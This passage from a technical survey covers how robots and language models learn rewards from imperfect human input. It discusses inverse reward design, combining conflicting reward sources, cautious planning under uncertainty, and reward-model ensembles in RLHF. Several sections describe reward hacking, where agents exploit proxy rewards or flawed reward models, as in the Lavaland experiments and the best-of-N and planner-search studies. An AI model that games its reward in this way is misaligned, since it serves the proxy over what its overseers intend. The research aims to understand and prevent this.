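In the earlier example with four possible goals, Alice wrote proxy a for a lawn, and the robot could not tell a, b and c apart. She now writes b for a second environment with no grass, where one route is clear and the other crosses one cell of lava. If a robot with no preference takes the clear route, multiplying the two likelihoods gives about 38% for a, 51% for b and 11% for d, while c, the goal of an Alice who loves lava, falls to about 1 in 15,000. This is close to the result from a single training environment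 with both terrains, but Alice no longer has to think about grass and lava together.

Ratner and colleagues tested whether people find it easier to write a separate reward for each environment than a single reward for all of them. They recruited 30 participants online, who used sliders to set the reward weights for a gridworld robot, both separately for five environments and once for all five. Another 60 did the same for a simulated robot arm moving around a person, a vase and a table. On average across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. The resulting behaviour in new environments also had 69.8% less regret, which is the amount of intended reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour.

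Part of that gain could have come from treating the rewards as evidence rather than from dividing up the work. So the researchers also applied inverse reward design to the single reward each person wrote for all the environments. This helped in the gridworld, but separate rewards still led to significantly less regret in both studies.

Follow-up studies found that, over a wider range of gridworlds, the savings fell to 25.7% for time and 43.6% for regret. Separate rewards helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains. With only two terrains, both methods were easy, and with all five, each separate reward was as hard to write as a joint one. Separate rewards clearly saved time with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine.

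The task in the studies was also easier than real reward design. Participants saw the trajectory they were supposed to produce, so they only had to translate it into weights and didn't have to decide what they wanted.

### When the inputs aren't independent

Multiplying likelihoods treats every input as independent evidence. If Alice misunderstands what a slider does, she will probably make the same mistake in all five environments, and the robot will count it as five independent pieces of evidence. Booth and colleagues found that most people rank states one at a time, which suggests that such repeated mistakes are common.

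Independence also fails when Alice can choose which type of input to give. Suppose the robot is heading for lava, and every correction she could make would still take it through some, so she switches it off. A robot that considers only the button press learns that stopping was better than carrying on, but it could also learn from her choice not to correct it. In a small gridworld, Jeon and colleagues found that a robot that took this choice into account became more certain that lava was bad and had less regret in new environments. However, it did badly when the simulated person picked the type of input at random, because it still treated the choice as evidence of what the person wanted.

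### When two sources conflict

In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) give the example of Alice, who asks her robot to clean her messy room. The reward inferred from the state of the room favors leaving the mess alone, which conflicts with the reward she wrote for tidying up. Their method simply adds the two rewards, though they would rather have the robot ask her.

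In *Combining reward information from multiple sources* by Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Perhaps she only says it to impress her friends, or perhaps she wants to eat better and keeps giving in. Either way, at least one model of her behaviour is wrong, and combining the models with Bayes' rule works badly. Suppose that under the first model, what she said has a likelihood of 0.999 if she wants toast and 0.001 if she wants cake. Under the second, what she ate has a likelihood of 0.0001 if she wants toast and 0.9999 if she wants cake. Starting from even odds, the robot ends up 91% sure that she wants cake, only because the second model is more overconfident.

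Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the robot to become less certain when its sources conflict. They start from two finished reward functions and list four desiderata for the distribution that combines them:

- **Mixed weights.** Some weights in each reward may be wrong, independently of the others. The distribution should therefore include every reward that takes each weight from one source or the other.
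- **Intermediate trade-offs.** Suppose Alice says she wants the shortest flight but usually books the cheapest. The options are $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5, $6 for 2 and $9 for 1. The distribution should include rewards that favour the two flights in the middle.
- **Informativeness.** If both rewards lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the distribution should lead to it too.
- **Balance.** The behaviours that the two rewards produce should come up about equally often, even if one reward uses much bigger numbers.

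Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), combines behaviours instead of weights. It produces one sample at a time:

1. Draw a random proportion b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories, generating each one with the first reward with probability b and otherwise with the second.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward that explains the whole set, as if a single person had demonstrated it.

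Repeating this with new values of b gives a distribution. The inverse reinforcement learning step finds a reward whose behaviour has the same average features as the demonstrations. So for every reward in the distribution,

φ = α·φ₁ + (1 − α)·φ₂

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the average features under the two original rewards and α is between 0 and 1. Intended reward is a weighted sum of features, so following any reward in the distribution is at least as good as following the worse of the two originals. This guarantee doesn't help if both sources are wrong about the same thing. It also covers only the environment in which the robot combined them, so it says nothing about lava that appears later.

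A variant called MIRD-IF simulates trajectories from every mixture of the two sets of weights. This makes it more cautious.

| Desideratum | Adding the rewards | MIRD | MIRD-IF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed weights | No | No | Yes |
| Intermediate trade-offs | No | No | Yes |
| Informativeness | If the two behaviours match completely | Yes, even for a single feature | Only if every mixture of weights gives the same behaviour |
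| Balance | No | Yes | Yes |

No method in the paper fully meets all four, and a cooking gridworld shows why. The robot can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but it can't undo any of these steps. Two rewards each give 1 for pasta, but one gives 3 for cake and the other gives 3 for toast. The planner avoids actions that would keep it from satisfying a reward that might turn out to be right.

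Neither original reward would lead the robot to make pasta, so with MIRD it makes dough, which is useful for both cake and toast. With MIRD-IF it leaves the flour alone, because one of the mixtures takes the 0 for cake from the second reward and the 0 for toast from the first, so only pasta is worth making. MIRD ruins Alice's pasta if each source has exaggerated the value of one dish, while MIRD-IF delays her dinner unnecessarily if one of the sources is right. We can't tell from the data which method is better, because that depends on how we expect the sources to go wrong.

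Adding the rewards together does worse than either. This produces a single reward with no uncertainty, so the robot makes cake or toast straight away. When toast was worth 1 and cake between 0.01 and 0.7, it always made toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to make the robot favor toast in this way, though they sometimes led it to do nothing. These results come from toy problems, and MIRD has to run inverse reinforcement learning again for every sample, which would take a lot of computation in a large environment.

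### Mixing types of feedback

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) notes that most early work on combining inputs used demonstrations and comparisons. Newer work covers more types and examines what each contributes. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops from a perfectly reliable teacher. With five inputs of one type, demonstrations ruled out the most rewards, because each demonstration is better than many alternative trajectories. With unlimited inputs, comparisons ruled out the most, because they can rank any two trajectories, including two bad ones.

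Larian and colleagues also prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment may not reveal every weight. Like a written reward, feedback of any type can only reveal weights that affect how the possible trajectories in that environment compare. If no route in Alice's garden touches lava, the robot needs another environment to learn the weight on lava.

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) trained one reward model on demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops, with a separate likelihood for each. Unlike with the off switch above, the person becomes more likely to intervene as the robot's mistakes add up, with recent mistakes counting at least as much as old ones. In a gridworld, demonstrations made the model certain about rewards along the expert's path but left it uncertain about most other places. Comparisons gave information about more places, ratings identified the goal, and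 stops identified the places to avoid.

Baur and colleagues scored the resulting policies on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward. Policies learned from all four types of input together scored between 95 and 100 in three gridworlds. In a simulated lunar lander, demonstrations alone scored 115.7, compared with 93.5 for all four types. The gridworld comparison favours the combination, which learned from 385 inputs, while the model trained on demonstrations learned from one. When every method had the same total number of inputs, a single well-chosen type often beat a mixture of all four in the gridworlds. In the harder control tasks, mixtures did at least as well as the best single type.

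They also tested what happens when the model is wrong about one type of feedback. With faulty comparisons, ratings or stops, the combined model kept at least 90% of its performance in two gridworlds. But when the demonstrator was less reliable than the model assumed, performance fell to 38% in one gridworld and 50% in the other, even though only one of the 385 inputs was a demonstration. As in the toast and cake problem, a source that the model treats as more reliable than it is can outweigh hundreds of others.

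MAVRL's uncertainty estimates also need checking. It builds on AVRIL, which was badly overconfident in Bajgar and colleagues' test. Baur and colleagues compared MAVRL with a slower sampler on performance and computing time, neither of which measures calibration.

### Adding language

Unlike the other inputs, language can mention things that aren't there. Alice can say "keep out of lava" in a garden with no lava. But people are vague. In *Masked IRL* (2025), by Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, a person shows a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee and says "Stay away" without saying from what. The demonstration could also have several explanations. A language model gets the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. It then suggests why the two paths differ, such as to stay away from the laptop.

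The language model also marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter for the clarified instruction. Training penalizes the reward model if its output changes when an irrelevant number changes. This keeps it from learning coincidences in a handful of demonstrations. Hwang and colleagues report up to 15% better results than earlier methods that use language, with up to 4.7 times less data.

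*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) gives language and demonstrations more distinct roles, using language to determine which features the reward contains and demonstrations to determine their weights. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add a feature for distance to the laptop, widen it to cover all electronics, and remove features that no longer matter. All three edits were necessary in the tests. A method that could only add features scored a perfect 1.00 in gridworlds where a feature was missing, but 0.59 where an existing feature was too narrow.

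Widening a feature partly answers the question of where a robot's prior about lava should come from, because a language model's training text covers lava even if Alice's training environment never contained any. But this method keeps only the language model's best guess at the list of features, without probabilities. Hwang and colleagues kept the inputs that their language model labeled irrelevant, because one wrong label would throw away useful information, whereas here the robot deletes such inputs. If the language model wrongly removes lava from the list, the robot can't learn to avoid it from demonstrations until someone's correction puts it back.

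## Choosing behaviour from the posterior

Once the robot in the four-candidate example has its posterior, it still has to pick a route. Suppose it is deployed where two routes differ in only one cell, which is the unseen terrain on one route and grass on the other.

| Alice's goal (grass, unseen terrain) | Posterior | Unseen route | Grass route |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (−1, 0) | 0.303 | 0 | −1 |
| b (−1, −10) | 0.303 | −10 | −1 |
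| c (−1, +10) | 0.303 | +10 | −1 |
| d (+1, 0) | 0.091 | 0 | +1 |
| **Mean** | | 0 | −0.82 |
| **Worst case** | | −10 | −1 |

One option is to plan for the most probable goal. Here a, b and c tie, so the route depends on how the robot breaks the tie. Even without a tie, the robot would ignore most of the posterior if it planned this way.

Planning for the mean uses all four probabilities, and it sends the robot over the unseen terrain. But it discards the uncertainty that the inference produced. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the average score of a route is the score under the average weights:

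E[w·φ] = E[w]·φ

The average weights here are −0.82 for grass and 0 for the unseen terrain. These are nearly the weights in the proxy Alice wrote, so the robot takes the same route as one that reads her literally. It would take that route even if b and c had weights of −1,000 and +1,000.

Planning for the mean is the best policy if the probabilities are right and Alice cares about the average result. It can also be cautious. If the prior had made b twice as probable as c, the means would be −2.3 and −0.86, and the robot would take the grass. But the robot's beliefs about the unseen terrain come entirely from the prior, so a designer who doesn't trust the prior may want a rule that depends on it less.

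### Worst cases and tails

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned for the worst case. Their robot draws a set of weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and picks the trajectory whose lowest score is highest:

ξ* = argmax_ξ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ)

In the example it takes the grass route, because −1 is better than −10.

They also tried choosing the worst weights separately at each step, which is more conservative. Suppose one candidate puts −10 on lava and 0 on ice, and another puts 0 on lava and −10 on ice. A route that crosses one cell of each has a worst case of −10 if the same candidate must apply to the whole route, but −20 if the candidate can change between steps.

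The step-by-step version worked substantially better in their preliminary tests. They suspect this is because the robot has only a limited sample from the posterior. The trajectory version needs a single sampled candidate that is pessimistic about every kind of terrain, while the step-by-step version can use a different one for each.

Either way, one very improbable candidate can determine the route. If b had a posterior probability of only 0.5%, the worst case for the unseen route would still be −10. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) points out that a vacuum cleaner that plans like this might refuse to cross a new patch of red floor because it could be lava. The paper proposes a compromise, the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst part of the distribution, such as the worst 10%. With b at 0.5%, the worst 10% of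 outcomes for the unseen route would average −0.5, and the robot would take it.

CVaR needs some care when the posterior is a list of candidates. With the original probabilities, the worst half of the outcomes for the unseen route consists of b's 30% at −10 and another 20% at 0, which averages −6.1. The usual definition, the average of everything at or below the cut-off, gives −4.3, because it includes all of a and d instead of only enough to make up the half. Brown and colleagues therefore use a formula that works for any distribution, as does *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021):

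CVaR = max_σ { σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / q }

Here X is the score, q is the share of outcomes in the tail, and σ is a cut-off that the maximisation finds.

Brown and colleagues then combine the two criteria, maximising λ × mean + (1 − λ) × CVaR. With a 10% tail, the robot in the example takes the grass route unless λ is above about 0.92. In one of their tests, an agent decides when to replace parts in ageing factory machines, where neglect usually reduces reward only a little but occasionally reduces it a great deal. The planner that used only the mean never replaced anything, while the one that used only the worst 1% always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in middle-aged ones. Settings in between slightly lowered the average reward but greatly improved the worst outcomes.

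### What the scores are measured against

Worst-case planning has a less obvious problem. Suppose the robot subtracts the unseen route's score from both routes' scores under each candidate reward function.

| Goal | Unseen route | Grass route |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | −1 |
| b | 0 | +9 |
| c | 0 | −11 |
| d | 0 | +1 |
| **Worst case** | 0 | −11 |

The worst-case choice switches, and the robot now drives onto the unseen terrain, even though nothing about Alice or the routes has changed. The unseen route is still ahead by 0.82 on the mean.

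The subtraction shifts the features in a way that leaves the posterior unchanged. It also leaves the mean planner's choice unchanged, because it changes both routes' scores by the same amount under any one candidate. But a worst-case planner compares scores across candidates, such as −10 under b with −1 under a, and the shift is different for each candidate. The route used as the zero point will win unless the other is better under every candidate. Zero is usually arbitrary in a feature encoding, so the designer has to choose a sensible reference point deliberately.

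Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three:

| Reference point | What the robot does when unsure | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Stays where it is | Stays put, if it starts on dirt, since the example has no reward for arriving |
| Average features in training, φ̃ | Behaves as it would have in training | Grass route (−1 against −10) |
| All available trajectories | Picks a trajectory that compares fairly well with the others under every candidate | Unseen route (−9 against −11) |

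The third subtracts log Σ exp(w·φ(ξ)) from each score, where the sum is over trajectories. The result is the log probability that a maximum-entropy planner with goal w would take the trajectory being scored. This treats missing a pot of gold about as seriously as driving into lava. In the example, missing the gold is slightly worse because the robot also has to cross grass.

The training reference did best in their tests. They think this is because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route. They expect the best reference to depend on the situation. If every available route crosses something new, for instance, the robot cannot behave as it did in training.

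A demonstration can also serve as the reference. Brown and colleagues tested this in a gridworld with red and white cells, where the demonstrator stayed on white. When their most cautious planner used absolute scores, it took a shortcut across a red cell, because white cells might also be penalised and the shortcut crossed fewer of them. With the same posterior but scores relative to the demonstrator's, it avoided red completely. Relative scores reduce the influence of candidates that penalise white heavily, because the demonstrator would incur that penalty too.

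### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inference and cautious planning together in Lavaland, a gridworld with dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They ran four versions:

| Condition | What the robot senses | Why the proxy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | One indicator for each terrain, including lava | The weight on lava made no difference in training |
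| Reward hacking | Two sensors with three indicators each | The sensors agreed in training, but lava looks like grass to one and like the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell | Alice fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain |
| Classifier | 50 numbers per cell | Alice's classifier can only label lava as dirt, grass or target |

In the last two conditions, each terrain's numbers come from its own Gaussian distribution. Alice's proxy gives +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. There is no lava detector.

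The researchers compared a robot that maximised the proxy literally with robots that inferred a posterior, using either approximation to Z(w), and then planned cautiously. Inference and caution reduced the share of runs in which the robot entered lava, both when it could sense lava directly and when it had only the raw observations. All the methods did much worse with the classifier. It labels each cell separately, so it has a fair chance of mistaking at least one lava cell for the target, and the literal robot heads for that cell. Inference was also harder, because the classifier's labels are a non-linear function of the observations.

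This shows that the method can keep a robot out of lava that its designer forgot to account for. It doesn't show that the robot remains useful, because the measure counts only lava, and a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. The researchers also chose their planning method by comparing versions on the side-effect and reward-hacking setups, which probably makes the results in those two conditions look better than they should.

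Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that the robot would also avoid the pot of gold. The experiment could not measure this drawback because everything unfamiliar in Lavaland was bad. In the example, the gold is goal c. By taking the grass, the robot accepts a 30% chance of losing 11 points to avoid a 30% chance of losing 9.

### Caution in language-model training

Language-model developers face a similar problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Training then pushes the language model towards responses the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy, usually the language model as it was before this stage. A standard reward model gives one number per response and no measure of uncertainty. To estimate uncertainty, developers often train several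 reward models and treat their scores as a rough posterior.

Researchers have combined these scores by taking their mean, their minimum, or their mean minus a multiple of their variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula:

r̃ = −τ · log E[exp(−r/τ)]

In the derivation, an adversary can replace the posterior with a more pessimistic one, but incurs a penalty that rises with τ and with the distance between the two distributions. As τ becomes very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing the posterior, and r̃ approaches the mean. As τ approaches 0, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst candidate. If the posterior is Gaussian, r̃ is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ.

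In Alice's example, with τ = 1, the unseen route scores −8.8 and the grass route scores −0.9, so the robot takes the grass. With τ = 100, they score −0.3 and −0.8, so it takes the unseen route. The Gaussian shortcut is unsafe to use here because at τ = 1 it scores the unseen route at −30, three times worse than the worst candidate's score.

Hahami and colleagues also show that a Bayesian derivation without the adversary gives the same formula with both minus signs removed, so uncertainty *raises* the effective reward. The caution therefore comes from a separate decision to guard against the worst case, rather than from Bayes' rule alone. Their paper is purely theoretical.

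*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested a cautious rule on best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and a reward model picks one. A larger N gives the reward model more good responses to choose from, but also more bad ones it might overrate. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512.

Their penalty measures how unusual a response is. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and they subtract its prediction error on a new response from the reward. They trained this network only on GSM8K. The table gives accuracy at N = 512 for a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

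| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty clearly helped, but on the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model (last column) worked better than using it cautiously, so most of the benefit came from choosing typical responses. Some of that benefit may come from formatting. For example, one wrong answer that lacked the required format for the final answer was ranked first out of 1,000 by the reward model, but fell to 996th with the penalty. The penalty will also count against a correct solution that takes an unusual approach, much as the cautious robot avoids the pot of gold.

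*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) uses a more conventional statistical method for best-of-N, picking the response with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward. It also proves a limit on how far that response is likely to fall short of the best one.

### Errors that every candidate shares

Pessimism relies on uncertainty being high where the reward is wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) states this assumption explicitly. Its method gives a reward less weight when the agent's value estimates disagree or when human annotators disagree. The method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in gridworlds, but the annotators were simulated, so the result is weak evidence that the assumption holds for people.

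Cautious planning can fail because it considers only the rewards on the robot's list of candidates. If b were missing from that list, the worst case for the unseen route would be 0, and the most cautious planner would drive straight onto it. Similarly, suppose every reward model in an ensemble gives long answers two points too many. The scores would be the same if long answers really were two points better. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no calculation on the scores alone can tell these cases apart.

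Adding more models does not help much if their errors are correlated. If J models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. Afrin and Shihab estimated that four real reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, and with that correlation even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

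They also compared ways of combining five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each GSM8K problem. The plain mean picked a correct answer for 10.0% of 120 test problems. Taking the minimum or penalising disagreement raised this to 10.8%, or one more problem. The model that wrote the answers was tiny and only 3% of its attempts were correct, so the test could have missed a modest benefit from either method. Using five reward models instead of one raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points.

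*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) found larger failures in simulated robots. The planner starts from a policy cloned from demonstrations. At each step it generates 256 noisy variations of that policy's plan, scores them with a reward model learned from comparisons, and acts on their weighted average. Searching harder means putting more weight on the top-scoring plans. The table shows true reward and success rate on a drawer-opening task.

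| Method | 500 simulated comparisons | 300 human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no search | 898 (10 of 10) | 898 (10 of 10) |
| Hard search with the true reward | 1,090 (10 of 10) | 1,090 (10 of 10) |
| Hard search with one learned reward | 504 (11 of 20) | 216 (0 of 20) |
| Hard search with a cautious ensemble | 801 (10 of 10) | 261 (1 of 10) |
| Search limited by a calibration test | 840 (50 of 50) | 852 (50 of 50) |

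The cautious ensemble subtracts one standard deviation from the mean of five reward models. It recovered most of the loss with simulated comparisons but almost none with human ones, even though the human comparisons looked better by the usual checks. The human comparisons matched the true ranking for 97.6% of the pairs on which the person made a choice, and the reward model trained on them predicted held-out comparisons with 97% accuracy.

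The problem seems to be the 55 pairs that the person couldn't tell apart. A planner choosing among 256 similar plans has to rank close cases like these. When the researchers instead dropped 55 random pairs and ordered the rest correctly, the robot opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. The five reward models had all learned from the same comparisons, so they made the same mistakes. Across the settings that Bakshi and Bose tested, disagreement between the models understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8.

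They also work out how much search is safe. Let σ be the spread of the reward model's errors across the proposed plans, and let s measure how far the planner has moved from weighting them all equally. Then

guaranteed gain = apparent gain − σ·s

Here the reference point for measuring gain is the average proposal. If the planner puts all its weight on the best of 256 plans, s is about 16. With normally distributed scores, the top plan is typically a little under three standard deviations above the average, so the planner can guarantee a gain only if σ is below about 18% of the scores' standard deviation. If σ is as large as that standard deviation, no amount of search is guaranteed to help, and the safest choice is to weight all the plans equally.

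The calibration test in the last row of the table estimates σ by checking how the reward model orders 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. With the human comparisons, the test led the planner not to search at all, which is why the score is slightly below the cloned policy's. The test relied on the true reward to rank the 100 pairs. When the person who supplied the original comparisons ranked them instead, the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs, because the test can't detect a mistake that the reward model learned from that person. With a second person's rankings, the robot succeeded in all 10.

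Caution worked best when the comparisons covered the situations the planner would reach. Bakshi and Bose used 500 simulated comparisons, half on existing data and half on trajectories from the planner. With these comparisons, the cautious ensemble scored 975 and opened the drawer every time, doing better than the cloned policy.

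## Identifying states the person wants avoided

A robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar, including the pot of gold. It could go to more places if it knew which states are forbidden, meaning Alice never wants it to enter them. Her written reward may omit some of these states because she forgot them or thought the robot could never reach them. But the robot can identify some forbidden states by inferring what she expected her reward to achieve.

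### A plan the robot can't carry out

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, describe a person who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The nearest leaves are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard, so the quickest plan uses those. The person wanted good tea but didn't think to say so. They did tell the robot to fetch the ladder, climb it, take down the good leaves and make the tea, but they didn't know that the robot can't climb ladders.

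The plan is useless as a set of instructions, but it is still evidence. If the robot knows what the person believes about it, it can simulate the plan under those beliefs and look at the final state. In that state the tea is ready, the leaves are good, and the ladder is next to the cupboard. The real goal must include the stated goal, and everything in it must be true in the final state:

stated goal ⊆ real goal ⊆ final state the person imagined

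The good leaves and the position of the ladder both fall between these limits, so the robot either finds a plan that achieves both or asks which matters. Asking "Is that all you want?" wouldn't work because, as Mechergui and Sreedharan point out, nobody would think to add that tea needs water when they can't imagine making it without any.

### Expectations instead of rewards

In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) extend the idea from the tea example, which has a simple goal and no randomness, to reward functions and Markov decision processes. They assume that a person writes a reward to get certain behaviour, and describe that behaviour as a set of expectations. Each expectation is a constraint on how often the robot visits some set of states. "Never enter the flower bed" becomes a visit frequency equal to 0, and "get to the target" becomes a frequency greater than 0.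 Later visits count for less, by a factor of γ per step.

Alice could write down her expectations instead of a reward, but the list might be very long, and she would leave out anything she thinks is impossible, such as the robot jumping onto the table.

The framework uses two models of the environment, the real one and Alice's own. She accepts a reward if every policy she thinks it could produce meets her expectations in her model. The reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal under it in the real environment violates one of her expectations. Unlike Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' definition, this one doesn't refer to an intended reward.

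### The two switches

Mechergui and Sreedharan left out the intended reward because they think there may not be one. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the robot can't act afterward. Suppose Alice wants the safe state but wrongly thinks the left switch leads to it.

1. Alice will accept a reward only if it makes the left switch the best choice in her model.
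2. The robot earns its reward for the press itself, so the left switch is also the best choice in reality.
3. In reality, the left switch leads to the unsafe state. Every reward that Alice would accept is therefore misspecified.

They prove that sometimes no reward is both acceptable to the person and correct in the real environment. They conclude that this rules out methods like inverse reward design, which look for one reward that applies in both environments.

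That conclusion is too strong, because step 2 depends on attaching the reward to the press. If Alice could attach it to the end state, +1 for the safe state would make the robot press left in her model and right in reality, and she would get what she wants in both. More generally, suppose she wants the robot to reach one goal state and avoid certain others. Then +1 for the goal and a large enough penalty on the others will work in both models, as long as the robot can reach the goal while avoiding the others in each. Mechergui and Sreedharan attached rewards to states in their own experiments.

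Inverse reward design can also handle the switches if the robot uses Alice's mistaken model as the training environment. In that model, her reward makes the robot press left, which leads to the safe state. The posterior then favours goals that value the safe state, so the robot presses right. But the robot has to know about her mistake, and in the 2017 experiments the designer was never mistaken about the training maps.

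### Which states might be forbidden

Suppose the robot can get from the garage to the target by the path, across the lawn or through the flower bed. Alice gives +10 for the target, −1 for the path and −3 for the lawn. She gives the flower bed no penalty because she thinks it is fenced off, but someone has taken the fence down. A robot that follows her reward literally will drive through the flowers, since that route is worth 10 and the path is worth 9.

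A simple way to find forbidden states would be to pick the ones with the lowest rewards. Here that would give the lawn and miss the flower bed. Mechergui and Sreedharan instead ask how the robot would behave in Alice's model. If she accepts her reward and expects the robot to plan perfectly, two things follow:

- No optimal policy in her model visits a forbidden state, so any state that an optimal policy visits is allowed.
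- Every optimal policy in her model visits every goal state, so any state that an optimal policy skips is not a goal.

In Alice's model, the only optimal route goes from the garage to the path to the target. Those three states are possible goals, and the lawn and the flower bed are possibly forbidden. These two lists contain all her real goals and forbidden states, but usually other states too.

A larger environment can have too many optimal policies to check individually, so the robot uses linear programs. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints, which computers can do quickly. Here the variables are x(s, a), the discounted frequency with which the robot takes action a in state s. Adding these up over actions gives x(s), which has to be consistent with the way the environment works:

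x(s) = start(s) + γ · Σ x(s′, a′) · T(s′, a′, s)

Here start(s) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for the others, and T is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. A policy earns Σ x(s, a)·r(s, a) in total. Let V* be the most that any policy can earn in Alice's model. The robot then runs two tests on each state:

| Test | Linear program in Alice's model | When the state goes on the list |
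|---|---|---|
| Might s be forbidden? | Make x(s) as large as possible while still earning V* | The largest possible x(s) is 0 |
| Might s be a goal? | Look for a policy that earns V* with x(s) = 0 | No such policy exists |

### Asking until a policy fits

The robot now looks for a policy in the real environment that visits every possible goal and avoids every possibly forbidden state. In the garden it takes the path and doesn't need to ask anything. But if a fallen tree blocks the path, no policy meets all the requirements, and the robot has to find out which of them it can drop. It gives each listed state a variable d(s) that measures how badly a policy breaks that requirement, and minimises the total:

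minimise Σ d(s), where d(s) ≥ 0 and

- x(s) = d(s) for each possibly forbidden state
- x(s) + d(s) ≥ ε for each possible goal

The ε corrects the 0 printed in the paper. Because x and d are never negative, a threshold of 0 would always be met, and a robot that stayed in the garage would satisfy every requirement. The constraint for confirmed goals has the same problem. Elsewhere the paper defines a goal as a state with a visit frequency above 0. Linear programs can't use strict inequalities, so a small positive threshold is the natural fix. It has to be small enough for distant goals, since with γ = 0.9 a single visit after 20 steps adds only 0.12 to the visit frequency.

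The question loop has four steps:

1. Solve the program. If every d(s) is 0, follow the policy it gives.
2. Otherwise, ask about a state where d(s) is positive, for example "Do I need to avoid the flower bed?" or "Do I need to visit the path?"
3. If Alice says yes, make that requirement compulsory. If she says no, drop it.
4. Repeat until a policy fits, the compulsory requirements turn out to be impossible, or there are no states left to ask about.

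In the garden, Alice tells the robot that it doesn't need to visit the path, must avoid the flower bed, and can cross the lawn, so it crosses the lawn. The loop always ends in a finite environment, because at worst the robot asks about every state.

This last program doesn't use the reward Alice wrote, so if several policies meet the requirements, the robot has no reason to pick the one with the shortest route or the least grass.

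### How many questions it took

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on five kinds of gridworld, with simulated people who always answered correctly. Each simulated person was wrong about something, such as which doors the robot could use or where the obstacles were. The table shows the average results for the largest grid of each kind.

| Gridworld | Size | Questions | Time (seconds) | Expectations broken by the baseline |
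|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11×11 | 14.25 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11×11 | 11.75 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 12×12 | 4.44 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11×11 | 2.44 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9×9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.42 |

The number of questions is small compared with the number of cells, which is 121 in an 11×11 grid. An older question-asking method, based on minimising worst-case regret, didn't solve any of the problems within 30 minutes.

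The last column is labelled inverse reward design, but it is a simplified version that computes no posterior and couldn't ask questions. Mechergui and Sreedharan gave it their own two lists, put a positive reward on every possible goal and a negative one on every possibly forbidden state, and planned with the resulting reward. So the comparison shows that asking is better than guessing from the same lists, but it isn't evidence about the 2017 method.

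The method is guaranteed never to break an expectation, provided that the robot knows exactly what Alice believes about the environment. If the robot wrongly thinks she knows the fence is down, it will conclude that the best route in her model goes through the flower bed, take the flower bed off the forbidden list, and drive through without asking. Each state's description must also include whatever she cares about. If a state is only a position on the map, and lava covers a spot where Alice expects dirt, the robot will conclude that the spot is allowed.

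The guarantee also assumes she perfectly predicts what the robot will do. An appendix relaxes this by letting her have in mind any policy that is good enough, not only the best one. A state is then possibly forbidden if at least one of these policies avoids it, and a possible goal if at least one visits it. This makes the lists longer, so the robot usually has to ask more questions.

### Judging imagined behaviour

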